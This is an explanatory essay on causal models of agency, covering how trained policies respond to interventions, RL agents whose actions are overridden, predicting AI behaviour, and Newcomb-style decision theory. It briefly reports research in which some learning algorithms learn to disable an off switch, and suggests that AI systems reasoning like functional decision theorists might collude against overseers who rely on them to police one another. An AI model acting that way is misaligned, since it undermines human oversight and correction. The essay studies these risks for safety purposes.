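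On this view, a system's policy is chosen during training, so a change to the data, the rewards or the simulated world is pre-policy if it comes early enough to affect the weights. For example, a program trained to act as the mouse would learn to head left if we moved the cheese to the left before training, but would keep heading right if we moved it after freezing the weights.

Training can also respond to facts about the world that the developers never meant to include. One worry about recommender systems is that they may push users towards extreme views, because such users' clicks are easier to predict. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In their graph, changing the user's opinions doesn't affect the reward, so the system seems to have no reason to change them.

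Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. Developers commonly build such models from the past clicks of people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the user model and, in turn, the trained policy. The system would then be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, even though the original graph showed no such connection. The 2021 proposal was probably meant for a different kind of user model, but the graph alone didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

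### Does a model revise its policy during a conversation?

A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour during a conversation. Suppose a model learned in training that lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives 0, and also learned to rely on messages about the levers and to switch after a failure. Someone then swaps the rewards before a conversation in which the model pulls a lever ten times.

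| How the model can find out | What it does | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It can't | Pulls A ten times | 0 |
| It sees the result of each pull | Pulls A once, then B nine times | 9 |
| A message at the start describes the swap | Pulls B ten times | 10 |
| Developers retrain it with the swapped levers | Pulls B ten times | 10 |

The weights are the same in the first three rows. Whether the decision rule is also the same depends on what we count as an observation. If we count the whole conversation, the model's rule already includes "pull B after A fails", and the model follows this rule throughout. If we leave out the conversation's history, the rule changes from "pull A" at the first pull to "pull B" at the next, so the model has revised its policy.

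Kenton and colleagues show how the same program can fit both descriptions. Their example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns from the results. Its code never changes. In a graph with separate variables for each round, the second choice depends on what happened in the first. They then remove the first round's events and merge the two rounds' mechanisms. In the smaller graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism for the reward to the decision rule, as it does for the mouse.

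What counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the graph includes the blueprint, the procedure labels it as the decision, because the designer would draw it differently for a different temperature scale. If the graph leaves the blueprint out, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision. Similarly, a trained model can look like an agent in a graph that leaves out its training.

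Fixed weights don't always rule out agency. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person about a change in ordinary language. We can tell a language model too, and one that reliably adapts to such news meets the same criterion. We could also describe a person's response to news as part of a fixed rule, but the person would be just as able to adapt.

A forecast depends more on whether information about the change reaches the model's input, and whether training prepared the model to use it, than on the choice of description. It also depends on how long the adaptation lasts. Over 100 separate conversations, a model that has to rediscover the swap each time earns 900, while a retrained model earns 1,000.

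### Learning algorithms that ignore a change

A change can be present throughout training and still have no effect on the policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions are sometimes replaced by others, as when a supervisor overrides a robot or a damaged motor misfires. It finds that whether these replacements affect the learned policy depends on how the learning algorithm values future actions.

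One test involves a program that can drink whisky on the way to a goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes later actions partly random. To see how algorithms can differ, suppose the whisky is worth 1, the goal is worth 10, and a drunk program's next step goes wrong half the time, making it miss the goal. Staying sober earns 10, while drinking earns 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 on average.

*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each situation and records results under the action that actually took place. It values drinking the whisky at the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, or 1 + 10 = 11. This assumes the best next action is certain to happen, so the program drinks. Another algorithm, *Sarsa*, uses the next action under the current policy instead of the best one. When something can override the program, the next action can be defined as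 the one the policy selects ("virtual" Sarsa) or the one that occurs ("empirical" Sarsa). *Evolution strategies* skip these estimates and compare the total rewards of whole policies.

| Algorithm | Value of drinking in our example | Policy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 11 | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | 11 | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6 | Avoids the whisky |
| Evolution strategies | 6 | Avoids the whisky |

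The last column comes from Langlois and Everitt's experiment on a small grid, with 15 training runs. They also prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa approach the policy that would be best if nothing overrode the program, provided they keep trying every action in every situation. Earlier researchers had suspected that algorithms respond to overrides if they learn about the policy they are currently following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its current policy but does not respond to overrides.

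Neither kind of algorithm is better in all cases. The two that avoided the whisky also learned to disable an off switch that could interrupt them, while the other two did not. In another test, the algorithms differed in how they took account of a supervisor who checked their policies in simulation.

The designer can change the outcome by changing which action the program records. If Q-learning recorded results under the action it selected, it would learn that a drunken step towards the goal is worth only 5. It would then value the whisky at 1 + 5 = 6 and avoid it. Although the physical situation is the same, the program now treats drunkenness as part of the environment instead of as interference with its actions.

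The procedure for finding agents assumes best responses, so these results limit where it applies. With the usual way of recording actions, an experimenter who varied the effect of whisky on a Q-learning program would find no response in its decision rule, even after retraining. We therefore can't treat a change as pre-policy just because it came before or during training; we also need to know whether the learning algorithm responds to it. The proofs cover programs that store a separate value for every action in every situation, so they may not apply to large neural networks.

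### Changing how one agent learns

When several systems train together, a change to one of them can alter the policies of the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this to steer a group by intervening on a single agent. They illustrate the idea with two companies that share a warehouse, where each can organise its robots to save space or to move items quickly. Company A's payoff comes first:

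| | B saves space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A prioritises speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

The agents are in equilibrium if both save space or if both prioritise speed, but the second is worse for everyone. Suppose we give A a bonus for saving space. With a bonus of 1, the worse equilibrium remains, because A gets 5 by staying with speed and only 3 + 1 = 4 by switching alone. With a bonus above 2, A saves space whatever B does. If B is still learning, it will save space too, and both get 9 before counting the bonus. But the method relies on the other agents being able to respond. If B's policy is already fixed on speed, A gets only 3 plus the bonus, and B gets 6.

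In Liu and colleagues' method, the targeted agent gets an extra reward for a secondary goal. It also gets an additional neural network, which turns its observations and its progress on that goal into a signal for its decisions. All the agents then train together. The method adapts Hammond and colleagues' pre-policy interventions.

They tested it in two simulated settings. In one, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the targeted agent's secondary goal was to reach a particular landmark. The other was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. There, the targeted player had to follow a convention, such as giving priority to hints about fives, because each colour has only one. Liu and colleagues trained each version five times. The main comparisons came out as follows:

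| Alternative | How the method did on the main task | How it did on the secondary goal |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Usually better | Usually better |
| Extra reward without the additional network | Better | About the same |
| Intervention on every agent | About the same | Better |

Agents that learned separately also did about as well with the intervention as agents trained with a centralised method. Agents could learn the convention from the extra reward alone, so the additional network mainly improved performance on the main task.

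Liu and colleagues take the results as support for their graphical analysis, in which the intervention removes the loop between the agents' decision rules. This evidence is indirect because the experiments didn't measure whether the loop had disappeared. In the warehouse game, a bonus of 1 leaves the loop in place, since A's best choice still depends on B's rule.

A further experiment in Hanabi added noise to the players' information about the cards. When the noise was present in both training and testing, the method still generally beat the alternatives on the main task, and the targeted player still followed the convention. The method had no clear advantage when the noise appeared only in testing, even though that noise was only a tenth as strong. These results fit the idea that the agents could adapt to noise they had trained with, but the experiment covered only one learning algorithm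 and one convention.

The method requires the designer to know how the agents influence one another, and Liu and colleagues chose the targeted agent by hand. This choice can affect how much the intervention helps. In a version of the landmark task with one very fast agent and two ordinary ones, intervening on an ordinary agent helped the team slightly more than intervening on the fast one.

### When a group counts as one agent

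Some systems contain several learners with different goals. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and the actor learns to choose the action that the critic rates highest. Suppose two actions earn rewards of 3 and 8. The critic learns these values, and the actor chooses the second action. If we swap the rewards, the critic revises its predictions, and the actor then switches to the first action.

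In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, the critic's payoff depends only on its accuracy, and the actor's depends only on the critic's rating. Neither payoff is the reward, but the actor and critic together pursue it. A modeller who treats the critic as the only agent could wrongly conclude that the system has no reason to influence the reward. A simpler graph omits the critic and shows one agent that seeks reward, which Kenton and colleagues consider accurate but less detailed.

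Jørgensen and colleagues propose a general criterion for such cases. A group is a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They are concerned that several simple AI agents might accidentally form a collective agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. Their criterion depends only on behaviour, whereas many earlier accounts of collective agency require the members to have mental models of one another. They formalise it with *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one, and apply it to actor-critic systems and voting methods.

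By this criterion, whether a group is one agent can depend on which of its members are still learning. Suppose we freeze the critic's predictions at 3 and 8 and then swap the rewards. The actor keeps choosing the second action, which now earns 3, so we would mispredict its behaviour if we treated the pair as an agent that seeks reward. The pair could therefore count as one agent during training but not afterwards.

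### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer often can't retrain a system or look inside it, and has to predict what it will do in a new environment from what it did in an old one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can learn from past behaviour. They assume that the system chooses the action with the highest expected payoff according to an internal causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the training environment.

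Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. The training environment works like this:

| Type | Is blood pressure under control? | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Fails | Works |
| 2 | No | Fails | Works |
| 3 | No | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Yes | Works | Works |
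| 5 | No | Fails | Fails |

Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose we deploy it for patients who also take a second drug, which controls everyone's blood pressure. The AI has this information but no data on how patients of types 2, 3 and 5 respond to treatment when their blood pressure is controlled. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the training data equally well. In one, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

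We can calculate the full range of possibilities. Among types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already under control, treatment 1 helps one more type than treatment 0, or 20% of all patients. The other 60% of patients could all benefit only from treatment 1 or all benefit only from treatment 0. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage therefore lies between

0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

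Since the advantage may be positive or negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The prediction is easier if the new environment resembles the old one. Suppose 90% of the training patients had their blood pressure under control, and among them treatment 1 worked for everyone and treatment 0 for half. These patients contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to treatment 1's advantage, and the other 10% can raise or lower it by at most 0.1. The advantage is therefore between 0.35 and 0.55, so the AI will choose treatment 1. With the same success rates, the observer can make this prediction whenever more than two thirds of the training patients had their blood pressure under control.

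These calculations are for an AI that knows about the second drug, so they describe a pre-policy change. If the AI doesn't know and its input looks the same as before, it predictably keeps choosing treatment 1, but the results are still uncertain because treatment 1 could work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients. If the second drug shows up in the input in an unfamiliar way, even the AI's choice may be hard to predict. Its rule for that input may never have mattered in training, just as the firm's rule for graduates didn't matter in a market where nobody went to university.

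Bellot and colleagues also prove that when an AI knows part of the environment has changed, and the observer has no idea what the change is, the AI's past behaviour rules out nothing, however much of it the observer has seen. Some information about the new environment can help, but it may not settle which treatment is better. If the observer knows only that the share of patients with blood pressure under control rises from 40% to 90%, the guaranteed range for treatment 1's advantage is −0.55 to 1, so the advantage could still be negative or positive.

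The ranges also widen when the assumptions are weaker. If the AI's model of the training environment is slightly wrong, the original range of −0.4 to 0.8 becomes about −0.55 to 0.88 in one calculation. The AI may also have learned to pursue a different goal that is only correlated with patients' health. If that goal is met in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the guaranteed range is −0.64 to 0.82.

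This all assumes that the AI acts as if it had a causal model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that even systems built without an explicit world model learn an implicit one. Bellot and colleagues argue that safety work therefore needs ways to infer or design these models. Data from other environments can narrow the ranges Bellot and colleagues calculate, especially data from patients who already take the second drug. More data from the training environment would not, because the calculations already assume that the observer knows exactly how every action turns out there.

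## Should a decision-maker evaluate actions or decision rules?

So far, the change has come from someone outside the agent, such as a government, an experimenter or a programmer. But an agent also has to imagine changes to its own behavior when it compares its options. It can imagine taking a different action while everyone's policies stay the same, which is a post-policy calculation. Or it can imagine having always had a different decision rule, which others could have taken into account. This is a pre-policy calculation. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about a problem in which the two calculations lead to opposite choices.

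### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw this as a mechanised graph. One arrow runs from the person's decision rule to the action, and another runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the prediction. No arrow runs from the action to the prediction. Three decision theories then correspond to three operations on the graph:

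| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[payoff \| action] | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | E[payoff \| do(action)] | $1,000,000*q* | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |
| Functional | E[payoff \| do(decision rule)] | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential decision theorists condition on the action, as an outside observer would. Someone who takes only the opaque box probably has a rule of doing so, and the predictor has probably detected that rule. The expected payoff of taking only the opaque box is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both.

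Causal decision theorists intervene on the action, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the action. The action then carries no information about the prediction, so the opaque box is full with the same probability *q* whether the agent takes one box or both. Taking both boxes is therefore better by $1,000 for any value of *q*.

Functional decision theorists intervene on the rule. Both the action and the prediction respond to it, so the payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000 again. Taking one box has the higher payoff in the first and third calculations as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

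The predictor responds to the rule because she studied how the person makes decisions. If a stranger grabs the person's arm after the predictor has left and forces them to take one box, the contents stay the same. If someone had persuaded the person a year earlier to always take one box, the predictor would probably have learned this and put in the million.

We could measure all three quantities by experiment. Suppose half of the population has a rule of taking one box. If we watch people choose, those who take one box average $990,000 and the others $11,000. If we instead randomly assign people to take one box or both after the predictor has left, half of the opaque boxes in each group are full, and the averages are $500,000 and $501,000. If we randomly assign rules before the predictor studies anyone, the averages are again $990,000 and $11,000. Everyone in the debate can accept these results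 and still disagree about which experiment should guide the person choosing.

### Acting for the sake of good news

Conditioning on the action and intervening on the rule give the same advice in Newcomb's problem, but they can give different advice in other cases. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an AI system that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the system a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system won't pay. The message explains all this.

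Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. An evidential decision theorist pays because she expects to lose $100 million if she pays and $150 million if she refuses. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

A functional decision theorist also refuses. A system with a rule of paying gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and its average loss in millions of dollars is

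0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

A system whose rule is to refuse loses only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 on average. The evidential calculation is wrong here because it accounts only for what the action would indicate once the message has arrived, and leaves out how often the system will get such messages.

MacDermott and colleagues also describe a theory that conditions on the rule instead of intervening on it. Under this theory, the system also refuses to pay, because its rule is no evidence about the scandal. They think the theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

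### When the money is in plain sight

Now make both boxes transparent, and let the predictor put in the million if she expects the person to take only that box on seeing it full. The person arrives and sees the million. Conditioning on the action no longer helps the case for one box, because the person already knows what the box contains. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so evidential and causal decision theorists both take everything. (One sentence in MacDermott and colleagues' paper has causal decision theorists taking one box here, but their summary table is correct.)

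A functional decision theorist compares rules. With the rule "take only the full box, but take both if it is empty", the expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

With the rule "always take both", it is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the functional decision theorist leaves $1,000 behind in full view.

To get this result, the person has to evaluate rules and also judge each rule by its average payoff over everything they might have seen, including the empty box. Decision theorists call this approach *updateless*. If we compare the same two rules but count only the cases where the person sees a full box, "always take both" wins by $1,001,000 to $1,000,000.

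An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. In the umbrella example, someone whose rule is to carry an umbrella only under dark clouds acts the same way as someone who looks at the sky and then works out the best action, because the rule doesn't affect the clouds. The two approaches differ only if the agent's rule affects what it sees.

The transparent boxes also show why the prediction has to depend on the rule. Suppose the predictor tried to guess how many boxes the person will take. Someone who takes both boxes on seeing the million, and only the empty box otherwise, would prove her wrong every time, so she couldn't be 99% accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by having her predict what the person's rule prescribes for a full box. That prediction can be right even if the person sees an empty one.

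### Playing against a copy

In a Prisoner's Dilemma from Soares and Fallenstein, two identical programs each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs can't communicate, but each knows that the other is identical.

Suppose the other program cooperates with probability *p*. A causal decision theorist holds *p* fixed and gets 2*p* by cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 by defecting, so defecting is better by 1. But two identical programs that don't randomise will do the same thing. Functional decision theorists therefore compare 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and evidential decision theorists reach the same answer by treating their own action as evidence about the other's. This reasoning still favours cooperating when the match is imperfect, as long as the other program does the same thing more than 75% of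 the time. At 90%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

Choosing a rule instead of an action doesn't settle this case, because we still have to decide what else changes with the rule. MacDermott and colleagues imagine two agents with the same source code, which a computer translates into a working policy for each. Changing one agent's policy could mean changing only that agent's translated program. This is *physical* dependence, the kind that ordinary causal graphs represent. The change could instead mean that the source code translates differently wherever it runs, which changes both agents' policies. They call this *logical* dependence. For example, two calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even though neither affects the other.

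The methods therefore give the following advice:

| Method | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action (evidential) | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the action (causal) | Both | Both | Defect |
| Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the rule, physical dependence | One box | One box | Defect |
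| Intervene on the rule, logical dependence (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A programmer who writes the code before anyone copies it should make it cooperate, since her choice determines what both copies do. If she can alter one copy afterwards, she should make that copy defect. Causal decision theorists can accept both pieces of advice, but they deny that a running program is in the same position as the programmer who wrote the shared code.

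This dispute matters in practice for AI, because developers can copy AI systems exactly and other agents can inspect their code. MacDermott and colleagues note that some safety proposals rely on AI systems to police one another, in the hope that none will gain by cooperating with the rest. Systems that reason like functional decision theorists might instead collude against their overseers.

### The case for choosing rules

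In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) base their case mainly on results. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists typically reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Someone could also reward people for picking the first option in alphabetical order, they argue, and that wouldn't make it a sensible way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor's reward depends only on what people do, not how they decide, so anyone can earn the million by predictably taking one box.

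Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of commitment. Suppose a causal decision theorist hears about the transparent boxes before the predictor has studied her. A binding promise to leave the $1,000 would raise her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it. The promise works like the leader's commitment in the earlier game, with the predictor as the follower. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to act as though one had done so, without having to pay for a promise or foresee the situation. They and MacDermott and colleagues both cite a similar, earlier proposal in the philosopher David Gauthier's 1994 article *Assure and Threaten*.

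A story from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, makes the idea more appealing. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a person with a rule of paying has an expected loss of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

A passenger whose rule is to keep the money has an expected loss of $990,000. Yet once in the city, the passenger gains nothing more by paying, just as someone who can see the million gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. That may be because paying also keeps a promise to someone who saved your life, so our reaction to the story is weak evidence about whether to take both boxes.

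*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) takes its title from an old tale, which is also its most awkward case for causal decision theorists. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, but Death has perfectly predicted where he will be. Survival is worth $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed. If Death is in Damascus with probability *p*, staying is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth $1,000,000*p* − $1,000. In one version of the theory, the man deliberates until the two options are equal, at *p* = 0.5005, where each is worth $499,500.

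Someone offers to sell him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it would give him a 50% chance of survival, worth $500,000, minus an average of $500 for travel. That is again $499,500, so by his own calculation the coin isn't worth $1. But he knows he will certainly die without it. Because he intervenes on the action, he values his options as though Death could foresee everything except this one decision.

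### Once the boxes are full

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one example, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin us. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the demand has arrived, because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed.

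Functional decision theorists sometimes pay blackmailers. In a similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000. Someone whose rule is to pay will always be blackmailed and lose $1,000. Someone whose rule is to refuse will be blackmailed only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, so refusing is better if mistakes happen less than 0.1% of the time. The average loss from refusing is $900 if the error rate is 0.09% and $1,100 if it is 0.11%, so a functional decision theorist pays in the second case. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second rate as 0.011%.) But this calculation averages over people who never got a demand, which is what Schwarz objects to.

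*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a person who must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because a simulation of the person chose the right-hand box. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, a functional decision theorist would take the left-hand box, because a rule of doing so saves $100 almost every time. He thinks that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

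In the comments on MacAskill's post, the decision theorist Abram Demski defends choosing the bomb. He argues that stating the problem requires describing how people come to face it, which includes the far more common cases where there is no bomb. He judges a rule by how well it does across all these cases. Another commenter notes that the answer depends on what the predictor's simulated agent saw. If it saw two safe boxes, it would have taken the left-hand one, which is free. The best rule is then to take the left-hand box when it is safe and pay $100 for the other when it isn't, so a functional decision theorist who sees the bomb would also pay. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent saw a bomb.

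Whether rule-followers end up richer also depends on which people we compare. Those who take both boxes get $1,000 more among people who see the million, but those with a rule of taking one box get $979,010 more on average among everyone who enters the game. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, but they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Appealing to results therefore can't settle the dispute, since each side counts results according to its own theory.

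MacAskill would evaluate acts and rules separately, so a good rule can require a bad act. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, but a beginner does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, it may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, even if defecting is the better act on a given occasion. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory correct if it advises its followers to stop using it before their next encounter with a predictor. But MacAskill's view is coherent, and it explains why a causal decision theorist could want her children to be people who take one box.

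Schwarz adds that we can get many of the benefits of good rules by changing what agents care about. In the game against a copy, suppose each program values the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and defecting 3 + 0 = 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. Cooperating is better either way, so even a causal decision theorist would do it. A proud person who would rather face ruin than give in is also a poor target for blackmail. Changing what agents care about doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in real life.

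### What would follow if a function gave a different answer?

A functional decision theorist who will take one box has to consider what would happen if her decision function gave the answer "both". The function can't give that answer, any more than 6,288 and 1,048 can add up to something other than 7,336. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from an impossible assumption, so supposing that the function gave a different answer implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. He suggests she could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

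Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions, but reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible, and that people manage to think about how others predict them. These examples are evidence that useful habits of reasoning exist, but they don't give us a method for drawing the graph. MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover logical dependence by observation and experiment.

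It may not even be clear whether two machines are running the same function. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines do the same calculation if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, but different calculations if it has the same meaning. The foreign calculator is physically identical in both cases, so MacAskill concludes that whether it runs the same function as ours depends on how we interpret the machine.

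These problems matter most in the case of the copy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the person beforehand, so the prediction physically depends on the person's decision rule, and we can recommend taking one box without a theory of logical dependence.

But it matters how the predictor makes her predictions. Suppose she relies only on nationality, knowing that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Changing one person's rule wouldn't change her prediction, so even a functional decision theorist should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods. Demski suggested to him that functional decision theorists could accept the result. That seems right if the point of choosing a rule is to influence those who respond to it, since this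 predictor doesn't respond to the rule.

### Is a choice an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Meek and Glymour (1994) argue that evidential and causal decision theorists can both follow the principle of choosing the option with the highest expected payoff given that one chooses it. The two sides disagree about whether a choice is an ordinary event or an intervention. If it is an ordinary event with causes that the predictor can study, we should condition on the action, and taking one box is better. If it is an intervention that breaks the link with those causes, we should condition on the intervention, and taking both boxes is better. Functional decision theory later added another possibility, that a choice is an intervention on the decision rule.

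An agent may also be unsure whether she is intervening, as Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, recognises. Suppose she thinks she is intervening with probability *i*, whichever option she takes. If we simply average the two calculations, one box is better by

(1 − *i*) × $979,000 − *i* × $1,000

She should therefore take one box unless she is about 99.9% sure that she is intervening. She has little reason to be so confident, because the predictor has been right about nearly everyone else. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern explains that a defender of taking both boxes could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that advice about rational choice applies only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if she were intervening, however unlikely she thinks that is.

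Even an intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect. Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* illustrates this with two weather forecasters. One gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai an 80% chance each, and the other gives each a 40% chance. We know that one forecaster is right, and we think it's equally likely to be either. The probability of bad air is then 60%. If we see rain in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as likely as the second to be right, and the probability of bad air rises to about 67%, although neither city's weather affects the other's. In the same way, an agent who doesn't know how likely she was to choose something can learn about other chances from her own choice. To prevent this, Stern requires that in a genuine choice the agent already knows how likely she is to choose each option.

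In *Interventionist Decision Theory Without Interventions*, Schwarz rejects the idea that a choice has to be an intervention. He points out that a robot's program may completely determine what it does, which leaves no room for an intervention in the technical sense, yet the robot still has decisions to make. He also shows that causal decision theorists don't need the idea. In Newcomb's problem, they can compare the payoffs if the opaque box is full and if it is empty. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so it also pays $1,000 more on average. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that the predictor foresaw her choice and still take both boxes.
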